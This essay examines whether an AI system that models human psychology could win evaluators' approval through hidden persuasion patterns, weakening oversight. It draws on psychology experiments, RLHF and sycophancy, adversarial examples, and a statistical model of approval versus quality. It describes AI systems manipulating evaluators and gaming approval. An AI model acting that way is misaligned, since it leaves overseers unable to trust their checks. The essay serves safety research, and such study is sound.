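# When an AI understands human psychology better than people do: consequences for oversight and interpretability

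## The claim and the terms it uses

Developers of AI systems rely on oversight, in which people check what a system does and correct or stop it. For example, raters compare a chatbot's answers and mark the better one, and engineers read a program that a model has written before they accept it. An evaluator is a person whose judgement developers use to train a system or to approve or reject its output. Oversight assumes that evaluators approve outputs because the outputs are good, or at least that evaluators can find out when they approved one for another reason. If a system learned more about human psychology than people know, that assumption could fail.

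Suppose an evaluator reads an answer about whether two medicines are safe to take together, finds it convincing and approves it. The evaluator would have rejected the same facts and argument in different words, but nobody knows this. When a colleague asks why they approved it, the evaluator points to the argument. The colleague checks the answer for tricks, finds none, and would have approved it too. If the answer is wrong, this is a false approval, an evaluator's acceptance of an output that is in fact wrong or harmful. If the answer is right, no patient suffers, but the approval is still worth little as a check because it depended on the wording.

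Voting data from a French website have something of the same outline. Compar:IA, which the French government runs, shows its users two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks which they prefer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, collected 137,293 of these votes and modelled the chance that answer A beats answer B as

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β measures how much voters generally like the model that wrote each answer. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in some feature of presentation, in standard deviations, and γ_f measures how strongly that feature is linked with the vote. With thirteen features in the equation at once, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more variety of vocabulary (the share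 of different words within a moving window of 50) went with 16.8% higher odds. An answer with that much more variety would win an otherwise even contest about 54 times in 100. Variety of vocabulary is harder for voters to see than bold type, and few would think of giving it as their reason.

This doesn't show that the wording won the votes, because better models may also write better-structured and more varied prose, in which case the voters were rewarding quality. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more in the ranking, but the adjusted ranking agreed no better overall with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and his co-authors conclude that separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies presentation and holds content fixed.

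### Three claims of rising strength

The worry behind the medicine case contains three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the others.

The prediction claim is that a machine can predict people better than people can. A system's human model is whatever it has learned that lets it predict how people think, feel, choose or judge. This model may consist of statistical regularities spread through a neural network, and need not be a theory that anyone could write down. Researchers test the claim by giving a machine and human forecasters the same new cases and scoring both. The result depends heavily on who the forecasters are. An experienced psychologist is harder to beat than a passer-by, and predicting people better than they predict themselves is a different test again. That last test matters most for oversight, because evaluators who can foresee what would sway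 them can guard against it.

The influence claim is that a machine can also use its predictions to influence people. This does not follow from the prediction claim, since a voter's age may predict their vote quite well, but no message will change their age. To influence people, the machine has to find an exploitable pattern, a regularity in human reasoning or emotion that someone who knows it can use to change what a person believes, feels or does. The natural evidence is a randomised experiment that exposes only some people to the machine's attempt. Even a large effect would not show that the human model produced it, because a machine may change minds just by supplying more relevant facts than its rivals. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British experiment in which models that included more facts persuaded better, while tailoring the answers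 to the person added little.

The strongest claim, the hidden-pattern claim, is that the machine influences people through patterns they cannot notice even on inspection. "Even on inspection" matters because people miss many things they could find if they looked. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI, lists an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. But a reader who compared the suggestions side by side could presumably have seen which way they leaned, so the experiment supports something weaker than the hidden-pattern claim. A proper test would warn people in advance, show them both versions of a text, and give them time and a colleague to consult. The hidden-pattern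 claim would be supported if they still could not say what had influenced them.

Such a test must also keep the content the same, and some studies already roughly follow this design. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had reworded. They tended to prefer the reworded versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though for many texts they had no clear preference. This is not very surprising, since the instructions to the model often asked for clarity, which readers can recognise. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, review confident and hedged rewrites of the same research papers. Confidence had a large effect on the scores under every neutral version of the reviewing instructions, while a contrast between native and non-native English had no detectable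 effect. Because the reviewer was a language model, these scores are not evidence about human readers. In both studies, the researchers also chose features that already have names.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes a person's mind by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences a person by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Simon makes much the same distinction, but usage varies, which matters when reading experimental results. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for both and calls the honest kind "rational persuasion". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, keeps that usage. Its measure of "persuasive efficacy" counts any change of belief or behaviour after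 a conversation, whether rational persuasion or manipulation caused it.

El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output as one that is likely to change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They also adopt the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between reason-countering and reason-bypassing manipulation. Reason-countering manipulation provokes an emotion or desire that the person is aware of and that conflicts with their considered judgement. For example, a shopper can feel a countdown clock hurrying them. Reason-bypassing manipulation operates outside the person's awareness, so they never get to weigh it. The medicine case is of this second kind, so the evaluator's honest account of the approval doesn't help.

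Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Many accounts treat covertness as central, but Michael Klenk, whom El-Sayed and colleagues cite, argues that there are counterexamples. Those who do require concealment differ on what is concealed. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), it is the aim, because the system works towards an undisclosed goal that the user has no reason to suspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses on hidden methods, describing the most dangerous and effective manipulation as the kind whose target does not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. A system can hide either its aim or its method without hiding the other. A travel assistant that quietly favours hotels which pay it commission may say only true and ordinary things, and a disclosure rule would deal with it. An evaluator, however, already knows that developers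 train the system to win approval, so if the method is what is hidden, telling the evaluator about the aim changes little.

In practice, persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart even when no influence is hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Hidden patterns would make this harder. In the medicine case, the evaluator inspected the reasons and was free to reject them, so by the usual description this was persuasion. The sign that it was manipulation is that the same reasons would have failed if they had been worded differently.

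No one has to intend this. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but an ordinary training method could produce the same effect without intent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a second model to predict those preferences. They then adjust the first model step by step towards outputs that the second one scores well. The procedure reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the raters know what that is. Bengio and colleagues warn that this kind of training may reward models for manipulating users. Its most familiar result is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy is fairly easy to recognise once someone points it out,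 but a pattern that no one has named would be harder to recognise. This is why there is interest in an independent audit, a check whose result does not depend on what the checked system knows about the checker.

### Three senses of "hacking" a human

Writers on AI safety sometimes speak of an AI "hacking" a person. In *Hacking humans*, a short post on the web forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2017) pointed out that the phrase can mean three things. The AI may convince, trick or force someone to take a specific action. It may change the person's values, so that they prefer different outcomes. Or it may overwhelm their independence and leave them a weak extension of itself.

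Armstrong wanted the distinction for his own proposal, *humans as a truth channel*, which shows what an ordinary evaluator lacks. In it, one AI explains to a person what the world would look like if some event happened. A second AI then receives a randomly chosen technical yes-or-no question about this and rephrases it so the person can follow. The person answers, and both AIs are scored on the answer's accuracy. Since the first AI cannot know which question will come, its best course is to give the person a good general understanding. In the comments under *Hacking humans*, Armstrong says that this arrangement, given other reasonable precautions, resists the hacking of actions and of values and fails only if the AI can overwhelm the person's independence. Part of the reason is that the first AI gains nothing by pushing the person towards a particular answer before anyone knows the question.

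An evaluator has no such protection, because the action that earns the system a reward is known in advance and is always approval. Hacking of single actions is therefore the sense most relevant to oversight, and the medicine case requires only this sense. Changed values matter over longer periods. An evaluator who has spent months reading one system's answers may come to prefer the kind of answer it gives. Each approval is then sincere, and the same evaluator would approve the answer again on a second look. Only a comparison with the evaluator's earlier standards, or with the judgments of someone who had not read those answers, would reveal the change. Overwhelmed independence would end oversight rather than mislead the evaluator, and the argument about evaluators does not depend on it.

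A reader of the post asked whether an AI would be so different from a charismatic human. Armstrong replied that people sort methods of influence partly by how well they work. They consider twenty minutes of quiet rational talk acceptable, raving to a large crowd dubious, and repeating one message to somebody for twenty days without sleep brainwashing. He feared that an AI could change people as much as the dubious methods do while using only methods that everyone regards as safe. Another commenter, Han, objected that this assumes the AI understands our social feelings better than we do, and saw no good reason to believe it. Han's objection fairly identifies the point in dispute, which is again the prediction claim.

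Armstrong also offered a test that does not require anyone to find the pattern. If an AI can convince any person of any belief under some set of conditions, those conditions do not constrain the AI, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. One could test evaluators this way by having a system defend an answer before one group and the opposite answer before another. If both groups approve, we cannot tell from their approval which answer is right. Passing the test proves less than failing it, as Armstrong's wording allows, because a system that could win approval for only some false answers would pass and still be dangerous.

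### Looking for a pattern without a name

Researchers can examine the machine instead of questioning the evaluator. Interpretability is the study of what a model represents and computes internally, in terms people can use. It works from activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a named property, such as the user's age, from those numbers. Probes are limited because researchers have to name the property before they can train a classifier to find it. The user representation is the part of the activations that encodes what the model has inferred about the person it is talking to. Researchers can also ask the model to explain its answer, but they need a faithful explanation, one that reports what caused the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. The distinction between faithful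 and convincing is important when a system is good at sounding convincing.

The evidence on the three claims comes from studies that score forecasts of human choices, experiments that steer choices or perception, trials of persuasion, experiments that train models for approval, records of assistants in everyday use, and studies of activations. Most of it bears more directly on prediction and influence than on hidden patterns, since researchers usually have to decide beforehand what to look for. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions. Something other than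 the number of cues moved the participants, perhaps good arguments or perhaps something nobody has a word for, and researchers cannot tell which by counting known cues. If a search finds nothing, the pattern may be absent or well hidden, and once researchers can describe a pattern, at least some people can notice it. At most, an experiment can isolate a remainder, the part of an effect that is left after researchers fix the content and account for every feature anyone can name, and that remainder may still be some ordinary feature that nobody thought to measure.

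## Why there may be patterns in human thought that only a machine can find

If part of an experiment's result remained unexplained, that would be direct evidence of hidden patterns, but there are also reasons to expect them before running the experiment. One is that a system could say a very large number of things to a person. Another is an analogy between human judgement and trained classifiers, which researchers have learned to fool. Most of the empirical support comes from older psychology experiments in which people could not say what had influenced them.

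### A space too large to search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls a domain "rich" relative to our intelligence to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones, and we know too little about its workings to easily rule out particular events or an agent reaching particular goals. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Physical tic-tac-toe, played between people in a room, is richer because a player can annoy the opponent, bribe them with sweets or choose the move most likely to fool someone with their particular psychology. Yudkowsky places the human brain between physical tic-tac-toe and the Internet in a rough list that runs from tic-tac-toe to the whole real world.

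The brain seems to meet both conditions. For the first, suppose an answer can vary in thirty ways, such as whether it opens with a short sentence or concedes a point before its conclusion. Thirty yes-or-no features make 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and over a billion complete combinations, and a researcher who varies one feature at a time may miss an effect that needs several together. For the second, nobody has a theory of the brain that limits what a paragraph can do to its reader. Our expectations about such limits come from paragraphs that people have written.

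The number of combinations is a problem for the machine too, because the votes from the French website are far too few to cover a billion of them even once. A machine has an advantage only if the patterns are regular enough for it to generalise from combinations it has seen to ones it has not. Neural networks do this well with language and images, so they could plausibly do it with human judgement, but that is an additional assumption.

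Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent in such a domain cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but not outside it, since the novice knows the program won't reach out and upset the pieces. An agent is usually uncontainable because it is smarter than we are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves.

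A system may also surprise us while being less competent than we are overall, by searching a part of a rich domain that people find difficult. This second way matters more here. In his notes, Yudkowsky mentions an evolutionary algorithm that made a radio out of transistors while building a clock circuit. The algorithm had no knowledge of radio and could do nothing else of interest. In the same way, a program might find wordings that win over raters without being generally intelligent or having anything we would call an understanding of people.

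We can predict the result of such a system's moves without being able to predict the moves themselves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who gives each of Deep Blue's twenty legal moves a 5% chance. Those probabilities may be well calibrated, but someone who chose moves at random with those probabilities would play far worse than Deep Blue. Similarly, developers who train a model on approval can expect approval to rise without knowing which features of the answers will raise it.

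Yudkowsky also describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which we would not recognise a winning strategy even if we saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they lack the facts that explain why it works. The colleague who checks the medicine answer for tricks may be in the same position. They would be worse off, though, because the householder would at least feel cold air once the machine was running, while an evaluator influenced by a hidden pattern notices only that the answer seems good.

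### Searching for errors in human judgement

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, came to a similar conclusion from machine learning. An adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make a learned system err, such as a photograph with changes too small to see that a classifier then mislabels. In the simplest classifier, the score for a label is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . An attacker who knows the weights can shift each number by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the total rises by

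ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Changing the numbers that make up a photograph by amounts too small to see can change the label an image classifier gives it, because there are so many numbers that the small effects add up. If human judgement worked at all like this, a text could win approval through hundreds of word choices that each had little effect, and a reviewer looking for the trick would find no single choice that explained the approval.

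Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems when learned systems in general have them. He had previously thought of human failings as like software bugs that show up in rare cases. The comparison with learned systems led him to think instead that people may behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, surrounded by many inputs that lead to bad behaviour. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what we like best could in effect be searching among those inputs. It could also, at our own request, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai thought deliberate attackers would have an advantage over defenders, because an attacker can easily check whether the target has accepted the intended values. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that.

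Other researchers thought the analogy weaker than it looks. One replied that the adversarial examples that fool current classifiers are very close to ordinary inputs, whereas explicit human reasoning has coped with circumstances far from those in which it evolved. People can also stop and think when something feels wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other. But both can err in the same direction, as when we reason towards a conclusion we already want, and we can be so confident in one that we ignore the other. He thought these checks often work against human manipulators, with cults and conspiracy theories among the exceptions, but doubted that they would work against a much more powerful search.

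A commenter also asked how values could be wrong when they are themselves the standard. Dai offered only an intuition, that outside familiar situations our values produce something like random answers, which we should not treat as what we really want. Much of oversight does not depend on resolving this, because it concerns matters of fact. An evaluator can be wrong, for example, about whether two medicines are safe together.

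The analogy is worse for oversight in one respect than Dai's critics allowed. An adversarial example built for one neural network often fools others with a different design, so a committee of networks gives little protection. If human errors transferred between people in the same way, a second reviewer would add little. Researchers have begun to test whether they transfer by showing altered images to people. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because the attacker of a classifier typically knows its weights or can query it as often as needed, while nobody knows the weights of a brain. Training on ratings does provide many queries, but they are spread over many people, so it is more likely to find a weakness that raters share than one person's quirk.

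### What people can report about their own choices

Explicit reasoning protects people only if they have some idea of what is influencing them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to manipulate the garments' smell.

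In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then answered questions such as "name a detergent", for which the target answer was "Tide". The pairs raised the frequency of target answers from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had said Tide, students mentioned that it was well known or talked about their mothers' laundry, though nearly all of them could still recall almost every pair. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said they probably had. But for some targets, far more students reported an effect than the pairs could have influenced, so these reports were not good evidence of awareness.

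Nisbett and Wilson also recount a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint, and all of them credited the twirling.

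Their explanation was that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than remembering what happened in their minds. An outsider could make that judgement equally well. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, had women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. This let them measure how much each detail changed the readers' judgements and compare that with what the readers reported. Outsiders who had seen only a summary of each detail also guessed its effect. The correlations were as follows.

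| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, an evaluator's explanation of an approval can be sincere, and even correct, without showing that the evaluator was aware of their own reasons.

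Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people who were warned and coached might do better. Critics who reanalysed the applicant study found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their reasons. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims were too far-reaching. The case for hidden patterns requires only the more modest claim that people sometimes give a confident but wrong account of what influenced them.

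Experiments on "choice blindness" also support the modest claim. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later suspicions are included. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to detect. People explained the choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones, and some praised features that only the swapped-in face had.

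Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. In a later study of jam and tea, Hall and his co-workers (2010) switched the samples after people had chosen, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

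Choice blindness shows that fluent reasons are poor evidence of what caused a choice, though it doesn't show that anything influenced the original choice. This is a problem for anyone who audits evaluators by interviewing them. People's memories of their earlier views are a poor check too. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which a persuasive student, secretly working with the experimenters, argued high-school students out of their views on busing to integrate schools. Many who had favoured busing ended up against it, and on average they recalled having opposed it all along, though they knew the researchers had their earlier answers.

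The experimenters could still see these patterns, however. Anyone can discover the position effect by rearranging the stockings and counting which ones people choose. The experiments cast doubt on evaluators' accounts of their own judgments, but controlled comparison still works if someone thinks to vary the right thing. Nisbett and Wilson often didn't know what that was. They had chosen situations in which they expected participants to be wrong about what influenced them, but their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be harmless had one. If psychologists guess this badly in experiments they designed themselves, they will probably miss patterns that something else could find.

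### What human manipulators have already found

People have been manipulating one another for millennia, and salesmen, preachers and confidence tricksters have found many methods that work. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes magicians who can steer a choice that the chooser believes to be free. This is a reason to believe that human thought has patterns the magicians' targets miss, but we can't tell from it whether there are others that the magicians have missed too.

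Some patterns in human thought can probably be found only by a machine, because people gather evidence too slowly to detect small effects. Suppose a salesman tries a new pitch. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in acceptance from 10% to 20% takes about 200 attempts with the new pitch and 200 without it. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes nearly 15,000 of each. Few salesmen keep records on that scale, and few learn why a customer said no. A widely used AI assistant has enough conversations, but it learns from them only if its developers train it on the results.

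The same arithmetic partly supports the objection. A trick that turned half of all refusals into acceptances would be obvious after a few dozen attempts, and plenty of people have had a motive to try. The large, simple patterns are therefore probably known already. Any undiscovered patterns are likely to be small, depend on a combination of features, or require abilities that no human speaker has.

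### Evolved vigilance

Evolution may also have given people defences against being misled. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect, which a falsehood may do as well as a truth. If speakers could mislead freely, listening would no longer be worthwhile. Since people communicate so much despite the risk, they can presumably adjust their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. They compare this to walking through a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us while paying some attention to where they are going.

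They also answer an experiment that seemed to show that people believe first and check later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal later remembered false statements as true, as the researchers had predicted. But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Mercier (2017), one of Sperber's co-authors, argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly believed.

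This is good evidence that people aren't easily fooled in ordinary life, but weaker evidence that evaluators aren't. Sperber himself says that vigilance takes effort, and that people put very little of it into information that isn't relevant to them. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question is closer to the Monishna experiment than to Patrick's family. The defences also evolved against human speakers, and they need to work only on average. leapsmag's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, an interview with Mercier, lists the checks people make: whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the speaker is competent, trustworthy and on their side, and whether the argument makes sense. These checks apply to claims and speakers, so they don't protect against an influence like the position of a pair of stockings. Training for approval also rewards answers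 that pass the checks, whether or not the answers are right.

People's vigilance should still limit how far a system can mislead them. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) describes mechanisms that lead people to reject messages that clash with their existing beliefs. A pharmacist would therefore be hard to mislead about a familiar pair of drugs, however the answer was worded, but an evaluator with no prior opinion about the drugs would have much less basis for rejecting a false answer.

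### Noise

A different doubt is whether there is much to find, because a great deal of human behaviour may be noise. In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a ball bounces without friction among three round discs of radius R, with gaps of width L between them. The rules are simple, but small errors grow. If the ball strikes a disc a tiny distance δ from the expected point, the surface there is tilted by about δ/R. The ball then leaves in a direction that is wrong by about 2δ/R, and by the next disc the error is roughly

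δ(1 + 2L/R)

In pinball with gaps twice the radius, an error in measuring the ball's start grows fivefold at each bounce and almost ten-millionfold in ten bounces. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately makes about four more bounces predictable, and more intelligence adds none. AI Impacts contrasts pinball with tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly, and chess, which they play far below the best possible level. If a rater's verdict depends on last night's sleep and a stray memory, it may be unpredictable in much the same way as pinball, and prediction studies have tried to measure how unpredictable such verdicts are.

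But noise limits prediction more than it limits influence. The word pairs doubled the rate of the target answer from 10% to 20%. The best forecast for any student was still that they would not give that answer, but the forecast was now right only 80% of the time, down from 90%. The students had become harder to predict even though the researchers had influenced them. Similarly, a system that wins approval over thousands of verdicts only needs to shift the average, and it doesn't need to know which evaluators will be swayed.

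### How large the patterns could be

Chess offers some evidence about how much machines might find that people have missed, because machines have searched the game far more deeply. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the chess program AlphaZero revealed no secret shortcuts to winning or attacks that can't be defended against. Arguably the main lessons for human players were to push the h-pawn a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns to restrict an opponent's movement. If human judgement resembles chess in this way, machines will mostly refine what people already know about persuasion.

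Chess programs can beat the best human players by choosing slightly better moves throughout the game, without needing an unstoppable attack. Small influences on an evaluator could add up in the same way over months of conversation. People have also probably explored chess more thoroughly than the wording of answers, because they have had centuries of games with clear results. However, unlike a chess player in the middle of a game, an evaluator who becomes suspicious can look up the facts or run a test.

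Some patterns in human judgement almost certainly remain unnoticed, since Nisbett and Wilson came across a fourfold preference while trying to do something else. It is less certain that any of these patterns are beyond human discovery, because people can run experiments too, with machines to help them. The size of the effects is even less certain. If a wording raised the rate at which evaluators approve wrong answers from 10% to 11%, no single evaluator would notice, but 10,000 more errors would get through in every million wrong answers. We can't tell from theory whether to expect an increase of one percentage point or forty, and a safeguard that works against the first might be useless against the second.

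## Why a good model of people weakens human checks

Evaluators' approval of an AI's output can lose much of its value as evidence even if no single wording sways them much. That value depends partly on what the system had learned about the people who would judge the output. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argue in the post *Thoughts on Human Models* that the more a system knows about how people judge, the less we learn when it passes their judgement.

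### The transit system

Their example is a very capable AI system that developers want to use to design mass transit for a new city. The developers think they have probably made it safe. They run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data for an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The developers must now decide whether to give the system the real city's data and build what it proposes.

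Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether we can trust a design that looks good depends on whether the system models people. If the system learned about tunnels and timetables but nothing about its evaluators, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also learned what evaluators approve of, the design may look good because it was fitted to their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish our actual preferences, meaning what we would want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as approval after a limited look. A model of human approval captures the procedure, so where the two differ, the system may have satisfied the evaluators at the city's expense. They worry less about a design that serves the city but looks bad to evaluators, because the evaluators decide what passes.

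People would also rather not be fooled, and a system that had correctly learned this preference and acted on it would not exploit its evaluators. If the system has not learned it correctly, Kumar and Garrabrant expect evaluators to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. This will vary by task. A convincing but wrong answer to a small scheduling puzzle may be no easier to find than the right one, but a forty-year plan could have flaws that nobody would notice for a decade.

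They compare this to an exam. The score is a fairly good measure of how much a student knows, provided the student studied the material. If the student studied past papers instead, it measures how good they are at passing such exams, and the higher it is, the less likely it is to reflect knowledge of the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant call the thing that evaluators lose an independent audit, and they describe the loss in terms of mutual information. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X:

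I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

When an AI system models people, its outputs are more closely correlated with the judgement of the people who will audit them, so the audit is a less independent check.

Taken literally, this is too broad. An expert designer and an expert evaluator would agree about most designs because both understand transit, and nobody should find that suspicious. A better measure would be the information that outputs share with evaluators' judgement beyond what the facts about good transit explain:

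I(output; judgement | what makes a design good)

This mutual information would be positive for a system that had learned, for example, that evaluators like maps with few colours. Garrabrant has since said that he doesn't mean mutual information as the actual test, and that the right concept may not have been invented yet.

Extra evaluators also add less when their mistakes are not independent. If three evaluators each miss a bad design 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If the system has found a way to present the design that misleads people in general, all three could miss it close to 30% of the time.

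### Selection inside and outside the system

Avoiding human models only partly solves the problem. When evaluators notice a flawed design, the developers debug the system and try again, so any flaws that remain are ones people missed. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation because the selection happens outside the system. Selection is in-loop when the system itself uses a model of its evaluators to choose between outputs. Kumar and Garrabrant consider in-loop selection worse because the pressure is stronger and acts more often. A team might debug twenty versions of a system, but the system might compare a million designs before showing one to anyone.

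The harm from repeated testing depends on how much the developers carry over from a failed test. Suppose one in five candidate systems is sound, and a test passes 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. If the developers discard every failure and start afresh until a system passes, that system has a two-in-three chance of being sound, however many they discarded. If they instead train each system until it passes, they may turn unsound systems that fail into unsound systems that pass, and the chance falls back towards one in five. Ordinary debugging falls between these two cases, because engineers repair the flaws that evaluators saw and leave the rest in place.

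This is a reason to keep some tests out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many rough measures of good behaviour, so developers can't keep all of them for testing. They have to choose which ones to train on, and the ones they leave out determine how well they can check the result.

### A worked example

Some simple statistics illustrate the argument. Suppose evaluators' approval of a design is

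A = Q + E

where Q is the design's quality and E is appeal unrelated to quality. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0, and they are independent. Q has variance 1 and E has variance s². Quality then supplies a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in approval, and the expected quality of a design with approval a is

a / (1 + s²)

The table compares two systems whose designs both receive an approval of 3.

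| | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the design is worse than average | under 1 in a million | 25% |
| Information that approval carries about quality, on average | 1.16 bits | 0.16 bits |

An evaluator who knew s could discount the approval by the right amount, but the evaluator sees only the 3, which is the same in both columns. One way to estimate s is to check how good the approved designs really were, as experiments that measure false approval do. Another is to list everything that contributes to E, but this fails if some of it is a hidden pattern.

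By the same equation, approval overstates quality more when a system searches through more designs for the one people like best. With s = 2, the best-liked of ten designs has an expected approval of 3.4 and an expected quality of 0.7. The best-liked of a million has an approval of 10.9 and a quality of 2.2. The extra search produces a better design, but approval overstates its quality by 8.7 instead of 2.8. With s = 0.5, the best-liked of a million would have a quality of 4.3, because the search would have selected less strongly for appeal.

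### What the example leaves out

The example assumes a value for s, so it can't show that knowing about people makes s larger. A system that knows nothing about its evaluators will still please some of them by accident. Knowing about them lets it vary its appeal on purpose, and training for approval rewards this. The same knowledge could also raise quality. For example, a designer who knows how long passengers will wait in the rain before they give up and drive will probably design better bus routes.

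The example also assumes that quality and appeal are independent. If their correlation is ρ, the expected quality becomes

a(1 + ρs) / (1 + s² + 2ρs)

The correlation might be negative if, for instance, shoddy designs were easier to make attractive. With s = 2 and ρ = −0.5, expected quality is 0 at every level of approval, so the evaluators' opinion is no evidence of quality. If the correlation is more negative still, the designs they like most are worse than average.

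*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical post about this kind of equation, also assumes independence. One reviewer of the post found that assumption implausible for the cases that matter most. The reviewer wrote that an expert's opinion of an ordinary proposal is a good guide to its quality, but that it stops being a guide at all if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Independent random noise is a poor description of the expert's error in that case.

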